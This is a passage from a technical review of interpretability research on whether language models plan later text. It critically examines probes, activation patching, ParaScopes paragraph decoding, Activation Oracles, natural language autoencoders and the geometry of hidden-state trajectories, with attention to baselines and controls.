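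They also compared the probes with the models' own forecasts. They asked the fine-tuned models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it, and showed the base models worked examples. They then compared each estimate with the length of the response the model had given to the original prompt. The rank correlation was near zero for the base models, even with the examples, and only slightly higher for most of the fine-tuned models, far below the probes' results. Rank correlation measures only whether the estimates put the responses in the right order of length, so a model could have scored well even if its token counts were wrong.

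Dong and colleagues infer that the hidden states encode more about the response than the model can report. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on many examples of actual lengths and the fine-tuned models were not. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, which may change the response the model would give.

### How much the prompt gives away

For the four classification tasks, Dong and colleagues report random guessing as the baseline. They balanced the classes, so always giving the most common label would do no better. The text classifier is still needed to test how much the prompt's wording alone can predict. For example, a request for an essay gets a longer response than a request for a date, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a duck than one set in a kitchen. Multiple-choice answers are harder to predict from wording, since word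 counts seldom indicate which option is sensible. A probe that predicts the option may be detecting an answer that the model computed while processing the question, before it wrote the explanation.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested a text baseline for response length. The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7 and trained a strictly linear probe on the end-of-prompt states from all layers, joined into one vector. The average errors for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K were as follows.

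| Method of prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same number (the median) for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 52.0 |
| Length of the prompt and word counts | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 42.3 |

The text alone therefore accounts for half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. Some error is also unavoidable, because a model that samples its tokens gives responses of different lengths to the same prompt. Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each problem ten times and found that the lengths typically differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens. No method that uses only the prompt could be expected to have a smaller error than that, and the probe comes fairly close to this limit.

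The probe picked up information that word counts miss, but word counts are a weak way to read a prompt. Merzouk and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small separate model predicts response length from the prompt. A stricter test would train the same probe on a different model's hidden states for the same prompts. If it did equally well, the information would be about maths problems in general, not what this particular model was about to write. This is close to Pochinkov's requirement that a predictor should capture the model better than it captures texts. The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but Merzouk and colleagues compared it with word counts in only one.

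They trained another probe to predict how many tokens remained at each point of a response. In 13 of the 20 combinations, it was more accurate than taking the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracting one for each token written, so the states during the response usually add information. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. On the combination above, its error was 66.5 or 67.6 tokens, depending on the shuffling method, compared with 34.5 for the real labels.

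On Qwen3-4B, the probe's prediction of how many tokens remained rose by an average of 73 when the model wrote "Wait", a word it often uses to begin correcting itself. At comparable points without that word, the prediction fell by about one token. The model may expect more work at that moment, or the probe may have learnt to add 73 tokens whenever "Wait" appears, because responses that contain the word tend to continue long after it. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their test.

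A probe can evidently predict response length accurately by detecting a number in the prompt, without finding a representation of length that applies elsewhere. For two of their datasets, they asked models to count up to a number between 0 and 300, or down from it, so the prompt fixes the length of the response. For counting down, the probe's error with Llama was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for a constant guess. Yet probes trained on one counting task beat the constant guess on another dataset in only 2 of 28 cases, both on the other counting task. Probes trained on natural-language datasets did so in 29 of 44 cases.

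This bears on a claim by Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) in *LARFT*. The LARFT training method rewards a model for producing a requested number of words and teaches it to count the words in its own output. To see whether the training changed how the model represents length, the researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained with the rewards alone, and one trained with LARFT. Each version responded to 100 prompts in Chinese and English, with target lengths from 128 to 512 words, and the researchers used linear probes to predict the actual length of the response.

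At the first generated token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. At the last generated token, it was already high at layer 2. LARFT gave the highest correlations at the first token and, overall, at the last. Zhang and colleagues call the first-token result "planning" and the last-token result "awareness", a kind of running count.

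The model plausibly keeps a running count, since it has processed the whole response by the last token. The evidence for planning has a simpler possible explanation, because the prompts state the target length. A probe that recovers this number will predict the actual length well whenever the model follows the instruction, and best for the model trained with LARFT, which follows it most closely. On the benchmark that supplied the prompts, the original model missed its targets by an average of 31%. Training with the rewards alone reduced this to 17%, and LARFT reduced it to 11%. Zhang and colleagues used actual lengths as labels to measure the model's behaviour rather than its understanding of the instruction, but the better a model follows the instruction, the closer the actual length is to the requested one. They needed to compare the probe with a baseline that uses the requested number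 itself, but they report none. That comparison would show whether the probe can predict when a model will miss its target.

*Why2Speak* compares probes for a model's decision whether to intervene with a TF-IDF text classifier. The probes beat the classifier only modestly before the model writes out its reasoning, but by a wide margin afterwards. Without this baseline, readers could have taken the early probe scores as evidence that the model had already decided.

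### Changing the states that the probes use

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models use the information that the animal probes find. Their replication closely followed Dong and colleagues. They gave the models the first sentences of 1,000 TinyStories, asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal, and kept the stories with one of the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more stories. They trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units on the models' state at the last token of the prompt.

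They then paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its states at the last token of the prompt, at all layers, with those from the second story. The next token is therefore the one from the second story, and any later attention to that position retrieves the replaced states. If the information the probe had found there determined the animal, the model should have switched to the animal of the second story.

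The intervention switched the story to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model Hanna and Ameisen tested. They left out Qwen3-32B because their software did not support it. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The intervention was more effective on Llama-3-8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also used, but even there it rarely produced the second animal. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the features the probes found are "not highly causally relevant".

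The experiment is evidence against the choice of animal being stored at the last token of the prompt. It does not rule out a choice made in advance, because the replacement left the rest of the first prompt unchanged, and a choice stored at an earlier token would have survived. The simplest explanation is that the opening sentence makes certain animals likely, that this can be detected in the state at the end of the prompt, and that the model uses the sentence again when it reaches the animal.

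Hanna and Ameisen add that the text before the animal seldom points to that animal in particular. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before settling on a fox. This argument matters only for definitions of planning that require backward planning, whereas the failed replacement is a problem for any claim that the predicted animal guides the story.

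Merzouk and colleagues had more success in changing the length of responses. They took their probe's weights for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and added this direction to the residual stream at every position while the model solved GSM8K problems. Without the change, responses averaged 227 tokens. Among the settings that kept the text fairly normal, the strongest in one direction reduced the average to 155 and the strongest in the other raised it to 283. At layers 8 and 16 the effect was erratic, and most of the stronger settings either damaged the text or kept the model writing until it reached the 1,024-token limit.

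Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of settings after seeing the results, and they did not try adding random directions of the same size, which might also have changed the length. More importantly, pushing a model along a direction shows that the direction can affect length, but not that the model relies on it without the push. They avoid the word "plan" for this reason, and write that testing for reliance would require patching or removing the activity along the direction during ordinary writing.

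## Decoding the next paragraph from one hidden state

A probe for response length or for the animal in a story can detect only the property a researcher chose in advance. Pochinkov had proposed a predictor that could describe the course of any text. Such a predictor needs a way to represent a whole passage, and a way to map a hidden state to the representation of a passage the model has not written yet.

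### The AI Safety Camp experiments

Pochinkov's team at AI Safety Camp began by looking for units of text larger than a token. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish kinds of text. For the first dataset, the researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct respond to 669 prompts, such as a request for a story about a machine that predicts the future. GPT-4 Turbo split the responses into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then removed the mislabelled chunks. The researchers also used CORE, a collection of web texts, and merged its labels into eight categories, including news report, opinion and personal blog.

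The researchers ran each text through Mistral-7B, averaged its hidden states over all tokens, and trained several standard classifiers on the averages from each layer. The best F1 score was 0.98 on the texts Mistral had written and 0.71 on CORE, where the categories overlap more. As a control, they trained the same classifiers on hidden states from a copy of Mistral with random weights. These classifiers did worse, and the paper concludes that the trained model represents genre.

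The team later took a less favourable view, describing the gap between the trained and random models as surprisingly small. They thought the probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning. A random network has learnt nothing about genre, but it still turns each token into a distinctive vector. The average over a chunk therefore reflects which words and symbols the chunk contains, and curly brackets are enough to identify code. The random model works much like the word-count baselines for response length. The classifiers also received chunks the model had already read in full, so even a perfect score would not show whether they could predict later text.

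The team also tried to divide texts into sections automatically. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of different tokens (1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles) and placed a boundary wherever it fell below a threshold. This method found sensible sections and could run while the model was still writing, but how well it worked depended on how broad a section was supposed to be.

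The one direct attempt at prediction failed. The team took 100 tokens of text from The Pile and had Mistral write 20 more. They then tried to use the states of the first 100 tokens to predict either the state at token 120 or a summary of the states from tokens 100 to 120. They tried simple networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, with several ways of condensing the 100 states into one. The predictions hardly changed from one text to the next. When they replaced Mistral's states with vectors from a sentence-embedding model, the predictions matched the correct texts only faintly.

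A predictor that can't distinguish between possible outcomes often outputs their average, because this keeps its error low, and that may have happened here. The state at token 120 was also a poor target, because much of it probably encodes the exact word at that position and the next one, which can change while the course of the text stays the same. The team came to think they might have worked too much on representing passages and too little on predicting them.

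### Two ways to read out a paragraph

Later experiments predicted text, rather than hidden states, from the position where a new passage begins. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) copied the hidden state at a double line break into another model run and found that it carried significant information about the context of the following paragraph. *ParaScopes* uses this method and a trained one, and compares both with baselines.

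Pochinkov and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers. Another model turned passages from educational web pages into writing prompts, each with a title and a vague list of topics to cover. Llama responded to these prompts at a temperature of 0.3, producing up to a million texts of about ten paragraphs each. They used the model's own writing rather than existing documents so that the paragraph after each break would be one the model was likely to write.

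The *continuation method* needs no training. The experimenter saves the hidden states from every layer at a paragraph break, then gives the model a new prompt that contains only a start-of-text marker and a double line break. The experimenter replaces the states at this line break with the saved ones and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. Because the prompt contains nothing else, the saved states are the model's only source of information about the original text.

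The *autoencoder method* uses SONAR, a pair of networks developed for machine translation. SONAR's encoder $E$ turns a short passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns the vector back into nearly the same passage. Let $p$ be the paragraph that followed a break, and let $r$ be a long vector of what the attention and MLP components in Llama's last 12 layers added to the stream at that break, after normalisation. Training looks for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise

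$$\lVert W r + b - E(p) \rVert^2$$

on average over 100,000 examples. To read a new state, the experimenter computes $D(Wr+b)$, which is ordinary text. The map is linear, but $r$ has tens of thousands of entries, so $W$ has tens of millions of weights.

### How much is one state worth?

Neither method reproduces the original paragraph, so judging how close its output comes requires baselines. In the most informative baseline, the model continues from a blank prompt plus the first $k$ tokens of the true paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues give the example of a section headed "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup", with asterisks around the heading. The first token contains only the opening asterisks, while the first five include "Simple Recipe for an", which shows that a recipe follows but not what it is for.

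The researchers converted every output into a vector with a separate embedding model and computed its cosine similarity to the original paragraph. A blank prompt with no text revealed is the bottom of the scale. Regeneration, where the model writes the paragraph again from the full preceding text, is near the top. It does not match the original perfectly because the model samples its tokens. The researchers also passed the original through SONAR and back to measure how much information SONAR itself loses.

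| Source of the text | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation method | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder method | 0.55 |
| Regeneration from the full text | 0.82 |
| Original passed through SONAR and back | 0.94 |

The continuation method's score is thus a little over a third of the way from the blank-prompt score to the regeneration score, and the autoencoder method's is a little over halfway. Revealing five tokens gives a score between the two. With a different embedding model, the continuation method scored only 0.33, compared with 0.44 for five tokens and 0.51 for the autoencoder method, so the ranking is the same but the gaps between scores depend on the embedding model.

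Cosine similarity does not distinguish a paragraph on the right subject from one with the right facts. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade each output against the original. For subject, they measured the share of outputs whose field was at least related to the original's, as archaeology is to history. For details, they set a lower threshold that required some basic shared details and a higher one that also required supporting facts.

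| Source of the text | Related subject | Basic details | Supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five tokens revealed | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Continuation method | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Autoencoder method | 76% | 57% | 3% |

A blank prompt led to a related subject 4% of the time and regeneration 99%, though regeneration reached the higher threshold for details in only 79% of cases. Revealing ten tokens led to a related subject only 51% of the time, so the autoencoder method looks better on subject. But at the looser standard of a vaguely similar field, ten tokens scored 84% and the autoencoder method 83%. Oddly, ten tokens also did worse than five on subject. This may be partly because the researchers excluded any paragraph of which the revealed tokens made up more than half, so the five-token and ten-token baselines cover different paragraphs.

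The two methods fail in different ways. For a paragraph that begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step", the autoencoder method produced clumsy, repetitive advice about migraine disorders, while the continuation method wrote a fluent paragraph that also begins with "Understanding" but is about sleep. Another original paragraph was about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The autoencoder method invented a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the continuation method wrote a template with "[Year]", "[Date]" and "[Location]" in place of the facts. GPT-4o-mini rated 53% of the continuation method's outputs as mostly coherent, compared with 2% of the autoencoder method's.

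The training objective may explain why the autoencoder method produces vague text. When a hidden state is compatible with several paragraphs, predicting the average of their SONAR vectors gives the lowest squared error. That average can preserve a subject the paragraphs share, but not a date or name that differs between them. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the method's incoherent sentences to the same objective.

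#### Beyond the first word and the topic

A text usually keeps to its subject from one paragraph to the next, so someone reading a response about migraines would guess that the next paragraph is about migraines too. None of the baselines measures how accurate that guess would be. The blank prompt contains nothing about the subject, the revealed tokens contain only the start of the new paragraph, and regeneration uses the full model. A fairer baseline would be a second linear map that predicts the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the vector of the preceding paragraph or of the prompt. Without this baseline, the 76% for related subjects may largely reflect the topic of the text so far.

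The continuation method has another advantage. The transplanted states include the one after the last layer, so the new paragraph starts with a word that the original model was likely to write at that point. A good opening word can do much to make the new paragraph resemble the original. In one example, the original concluded an essay with "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", while the continuation method produced "In conclusion, the concept of 'nothingness'" and then discussed physics. The state evidently contained information that a conclusion was due and how to phrase it, but the model did not recover the subject. Pochinkov and colleagues note that embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text, which would raise the similarity score of such a paragraph.

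In its normal context, the model could have used attention to retrieve "meritocracy" from earlier positions, but the blank prompt removes them. When the continuation method fails, the model may therefore be keeping the subject elsewhere and fetching it when needed, or a single transplanted position may have too little influence on the new text. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect the second explanation and suggest giving the transplanted states more weight.

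The abstract of *ParaScopes* describes the decoded information as equivalent to "5+ tokens of future context". This measures how much information was decoded, not how far ahead it extends. Someone who knows only that a recipe for pumpkin soup comes next might reconstruct the section as well as someone who has seen its first five tokens. A score equal to five revealed tokens also doesn't imply that the model has planned nothing beyond the fifth. The model's reconstructions were as close to the original with about 20 revealed tokens as with 100, so the measure barely changes after the opening sentence.

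The autoencoder method, like any trained decoder, may also infer more than the state contains. If closing paragraphs about health usually encourage the reader to manage their symptoms, the map can learn to produce such a paragraph from a state that contains only "health" and "conclusion". Replacing the linear map with a network with two large hidden layers did not improve the results. This suggests that extra decoding power adds little, but it doesn't show how much the linear map already infers. The continuation method requires no additional training, but its decoder is Llama itself, which is very good at building a plausible paragraph from a few hints.

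They also argue that agreement between two different methods makes a purely spurious result less likely. The methods tend to succeed on the same paragraphs, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.82 between the linear map and the larger network. But some paragraphs are easier to guess, which would also produce agreement. Pochinkov thinks the evidence for explicit planning in this model is weak and sees stronger signs of "implicit steering", where a model follows familiar steps from one state to the next without representing where they lead.

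### Outlines of a whole response

The researchers then tried the autoencoder method on entire responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each response in four or five bullet points, and SONAR encoded the summary as a vector. A linear map then predicted that vector from the small model's states at the line break between the prompt and the response.

The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% had even minimal details in common, compared with more than half when decoding the next paragraph. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs". An outline about student loans became a list about school expenditure that repeated "Increased Expenditure" many times.

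Even the match in subject is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompts named the topics the text should cover. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that this small model either does not plan at the scale of an outline or does not represent the plan in a form that a linear map can decode. The poor result may also be partly due to SONAR, which was designed for single sentences, not numbered lists of headings and subheadings.

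### Where and when the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues switched to Gemma-2-9B-it for two further experiments, according to an online version of the work. *ParaScopes* does not name a new model when it introduces the first of these, but it refers to 42 layers, which does not fit Llama-3.2-3B.

The first experiment tests which layers matter. The researchers had Gemma write about cleaning a house and then, in a second paragraph, about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the states at the paragraph break in both runs and built hybrids that combined the states up to layer $K$ from one run with the states above it from the other. They then used the continuation method to turn each hybrid into text. Because single outputs varied a lot, they generated 64 outputs and scored the one closest to each original paragraph.

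Changing the source of the first 25 layers shifted the similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35, it shifted by 0.15 to 0.25. It jumped again by about 0.1 at the last layer, which the paper attributes to the change in the first word. Information about the next topic therefore seems to be in the upper-middle layers, roughly 60% to 80% of the way up. This result rests on one pair of topics, and taking the best of 64 outputs measures what the states can produce, which may be far from what they usually produce.

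In the second experiment, the researchers tested when the next paragraph's topic appears in the hidden states. They used 20 prompts that asked for a paragraph about one topic and then a paragraph about another, without naming either topic in the text, so that the second paragraph's first word would not give away its topic. They applied the continuation method to the states at each of the ten positions before and after the break, generated 64 texts from each, and compared them with the true second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. For a passage that moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture, the text generated from states just before the break had almost nothing to do with architecture.

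*ParaScopes* describes this as myopic, meaning that the model plans a paragraph only when it reaches the break before it. But the continuation method can detect only what the model would write *next*. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will lead the model to finish that sentence, and probably to continue the paragraph, even if the state also contains the information that Mayan architecture comes later. A map trained to predict the second paragraph from states before the break would be a better test. The rise after the break is also unsurprising, because the model has already written some of the new paragraph by then.

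An additional experiment indicates that the paragraph break triggers the model to retrieve the next topic. The researchers replaced tokens near the end of the first paragraph, or early in the second, with a double line break and applied the continuation method there. When the inserted break came five tokens before the true one, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. So the model could switch to the next topic before it had finished the first paragraph. It did not need to store the topic in advance, because the prompt named it and attention could retrieve it at any time.

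The results varied a lot between texts, however, and the researchers conclude that a line break has this effect only in some cases. At the true break, where the replacement changes nothing, this experiment gave 0.62 while the earlier one gave 0.48, a difference that is unexplained.

### Decoders that answer in words

Other researchers have built decoders that describe hidden states in plain language. The simplest is Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), which inserts a hidden state into a prompt and has the model that produced the state continue the text. The continuation method is a version of this with an almost empty prompt. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a decoder to answer questions about hidden states, such as what tone or persona a model's instructions prescribe.

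Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the saved state $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

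$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers the question in words. In one of its three training tasks, it is given the states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding this task made the oracles better at other tasks, such as naming a secret word that a model had learnt to hint at but never say. This improvement does not measure how well an oracle can predict later text, and their main tests did not involve planning.

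The training task would be a poor test of planning in any case. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that predicting how an existing web text continues requires knowledge of the text so far, but not necessarily of what the model is computing. An oracle can reconstruct the preceding words from the hidden states and then guess the continuation as any language model would. They call this text inversion, and it also makes an oracle's answers to other questions hard to evaluate.

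Their remedy is to train on text that the model under study wrote and to choose questions more carefully. They had another language model split the studied model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its hidden states. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero corresponds to chance. The benchmark covers many tasks, so the gain does not show how much of the remaining reasoning the oracle could predict. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle trained with a similar emphasis. In a quarter of its training examples, the oracle has to give the model's response or the next step in the model's reasoning.

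Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last token's state, and 2.10 when it was given the states of the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's own when it answered the same question from the full text. Both scores are low, but they suggest that the oracle used something beyond the words. They also suggest that the relevant information is spread over many positions. If so, methods like ParaScopes that read a single state will miss some of it.

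Oracles are not yet reliable enough to establish whether a model has a plan. Bauer and colleagues report that their oracles still often invent details. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a plan, the model may still have one, because a state may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) emphasises.

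#### Explanations that have to reconstruct the state

The most direct claim about later text comes from a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A verbaliser $V$ describes a hidden state $h$ in a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ has to recover the state from the text alone. Training minimises

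$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h),$$

so a description does well when it contains whatever is needed to rebuild the state. The autoencoders in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance between states.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in another language. The researchers studied five such responses, each in a different language, and found that the explanations named the language well before the model wrote a word of it. Because all five responses contained the switch, the researchers could not measure from them how often the explanations name a language that never appears.

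The best-studied case is the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the explanation of Opus 4.6's state mentions a rabbit and suggests endings that contain the word, and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". But the explanation also mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that explanations often get the theme right and specific details wrong. The verbaliser could also have guessed the rhyme, because it learnt to summarise the text up to a given token before the main training, and "carrot" and "grab it" are strong hints.

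The researchers therefore tested the explanation by changing it. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting states to the model's state at the line break. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which no longer rhymes.

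The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Adding a direction that represents mice could also make a model mention mice without replacing any plan. Still, a change at the line break alone affected a word at the end of the next line, and the words in between formed a grammatical sentence. In the smaller open models that *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examined, interventions at the same position determined the next token but lost their effect before the line ended.

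## The geometry of hidden-state trajectories

Decoders turn one hidden state, or a short run of states, into words. Other methods ignore what the states contain and measure how they move. If a model is heading towards a particular ending, its states might drift steadily in one direction as it writes, and a sharp turn might mean it is now heading towards a different ending. Most of these measurements need no labels or training, so they can be applied to any text. But a path can have a regular shape for many reasons unrelated to later text.

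### Extracting and measuring a path

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares how two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, reason about law, science, code and maths. The model first writes a response of up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. In a second pass, the program runs the prompt and response through the model together and saves the last layer's state at every position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so this pass gives the same states the model computed while writing.

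Let $h_0$ be the state at the last token of the prompt and $h_t$ the state at the $t$-th token of the response. The path is the matrix $[h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T]$, and its steps are $v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$. A real state has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the usual measures. Suppose the states are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), so the path goes one unit right and then one unit up.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
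|---|---|---|
| Path length | $\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert$ | 2 |
| Net displacement | $\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert$ | 1.41 |
| Straightness | displacement divided by length | 0.71 |
| Turn between steps | $\arccos \dfrac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$ | 90° |

The same measures work for the path of one token through the layers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the average turn from layer to layer and the path's length divided by its displacement, which is the reciprocal of straightness.

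A path that follows only the latest hidden state leaves out a lot, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier position. Two texts could therefore pass through nearly the same point and still continue differently a few words later. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats text generation as a dynamical system whose state is the whole window of hidden states.

### Paths through the layers

Sarfati and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each chunk through the layers. The paths clustered around a common route.

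To find out how many dimensions are needed to describe the paths, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the $K$ directions of greatest variation after each layer and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. With 256 directions, the change was about 10% of the difference between the probabilities for unrelated texts. The important directions rotate from layer to layer, so the same 256 would not work for every layer. They therefore describe the paths as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, of about 256 dimensions.

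They then wrote an equation to predict the position $x$ of a token after layer $t+\tau$ from its position after layer $t$:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top} x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the directions along which the cloud of tokens varies after layer $t$, in order of importance. Multiplying by $R(t)^{\top}$ gives a token's coordinates along these directions. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ scales each coordinate to match the change in the cloud's spread between the two layers, and $R(t+\tau)$ rotates the result into the directions of the later cloud. The last term, $w$, is the remaining error. Although a transformer's computation is deterministic, the researchers model this error as random noise with mean zero and variance $\alpha e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}$ in every coordinate. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ is about 0.18, so the variance grows by about a fifth with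 each layer. By interpolating between layers, they also obtained a continuous version, similar to the equation for a particle carried by a current and pushed by random collisions.

The equation fits the cloud as a whole very well. A linear classifier trained to tell extrapolated positions from real ones was right between 46% and 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test is easier to pass than it appears, because $R$ and $\Lambda$ come from the real clouds at both layers, so the extrapolated cloud necessarily has the same spread as the real one in every direction.

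The fit is much looser for individual tokens. The variance of the error depends on the layer where the extrapolation ends, not on where it starts, so a prediction for layer 21 is about as inaccurate from layer 20 as from layer 12. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the "meaning" of a text is in the individual variation around the common route. If so, the equation treats the information needed to forecast a particular text as noise.

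Their control experiments are more thorough than most. Chunks of random tokens followed a similar route to real text, though a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise no longer followed the equation. When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, the paths stopped at layer 12 and only diffused from there. Training therefore produces the route, but real text and random tokens share much of it. The equation also held for Llama 2 7B. It failed at the last layer for Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, and the researchers could not explain why.

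A path through the layers ends in the probabilities for the next token, so its shape concerns only that token. Some researchers use such paths to judge whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites a method that uses the steps between layers to do this, and reports that the steps alone do not determine what the model is computing.

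### Zigzags along the text

Along token positions, a path depends heavily on which tokens the text contains. The state above "the" differs a good deal from the state above "rabbit", so the path jumps at every word even while the subject stays the same. A simple calculation shows what this does to the angles. Suppose every state lies at random around a common average, independently of its neighbours, with total variance $\sigma^2$. Each step then has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2$. Successive steps share a state, which the first step adds and the next subtracts, so their average dot product is $-\sigma^2$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about

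$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -0.5,$$

which is a turn of 120°. States with no order at all produce a strong zigzag.

Anderson found an average cosine between −0.40 and −0.42 in all four subjects and for both sizes of model, and called it a universal oscillation. Anderson proposed that attention and MLP components cause it by pushing the state in opposing directions. But these components alternate from layer to layer, whereas Anderson measured steps between positions within a single layer. Anderson also took zero as the value for random movement, which is correct for a random walk, where each step starts from the previous state, but not for independent states. One would expect a value of −0.4 if the states mostly reflected the current token, with a smaller part that changes slowly.

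Taking one state per sentence should reduce the influence of single tokens. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Carson and Reisizadeh do this and describe the path with the equation

$$dh = \mu(h, Z)\,dt + B(h, Z)\,dW.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average drift from a given state, $B$ scales the random part $dW$, and $Z$ is a hidden regime that can change partway through a text. The drift can be used to forecast later states, which is closer to Pochinkov's aim than describing the path so far. But the forecast is an average, and someone would still have to convert the predicted state into a topic or a sentence.

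### Reading times and the three-word window

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, used trajectories to study how people read. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and the standard predictor of this slowing is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word in its context. Barenholtz tested whether the recent direction of the model's hidden states predicts any slowing that surprisal does not.

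The measure is called trajectory extrapolation error. For each word, Barenholtz fits a straight line to the hidden states of the three words before it, extends the line by one step, and measures the distance from there to the word's actual state. With a least-squares fit, the predicted state works out as

$$\hat h_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}\right).$$

For the three points in the earlier example, this gives (1.67, 1.33). If the next state were (1,2), the error would be 0.94.

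The main tests used layer 6 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and reading times from 181 people for ten stories totalling about 10,000 words. Extrapolation error had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044) and predicted reading times independently of it. Its effect was small. Compared with words that scored low on both measures, words with high extrapolation error alone took about 0.8% longer to read, and words with high surprisal alone about 4% longer. The result also held for two Pythia models, which encode word order differently from GPT-2.

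Barenholtz interprets the error as the effort of leaving an established direction, but the earlier words may account for part of it. If the states were independent, the formula implies that about 70% of the squared error would come from the three preceding words and 30% from the current one. People often slow down just after a difficult word, and the analysis controls for the previous word's reading time but not for the length, frequency or surprisal of the preceding words.

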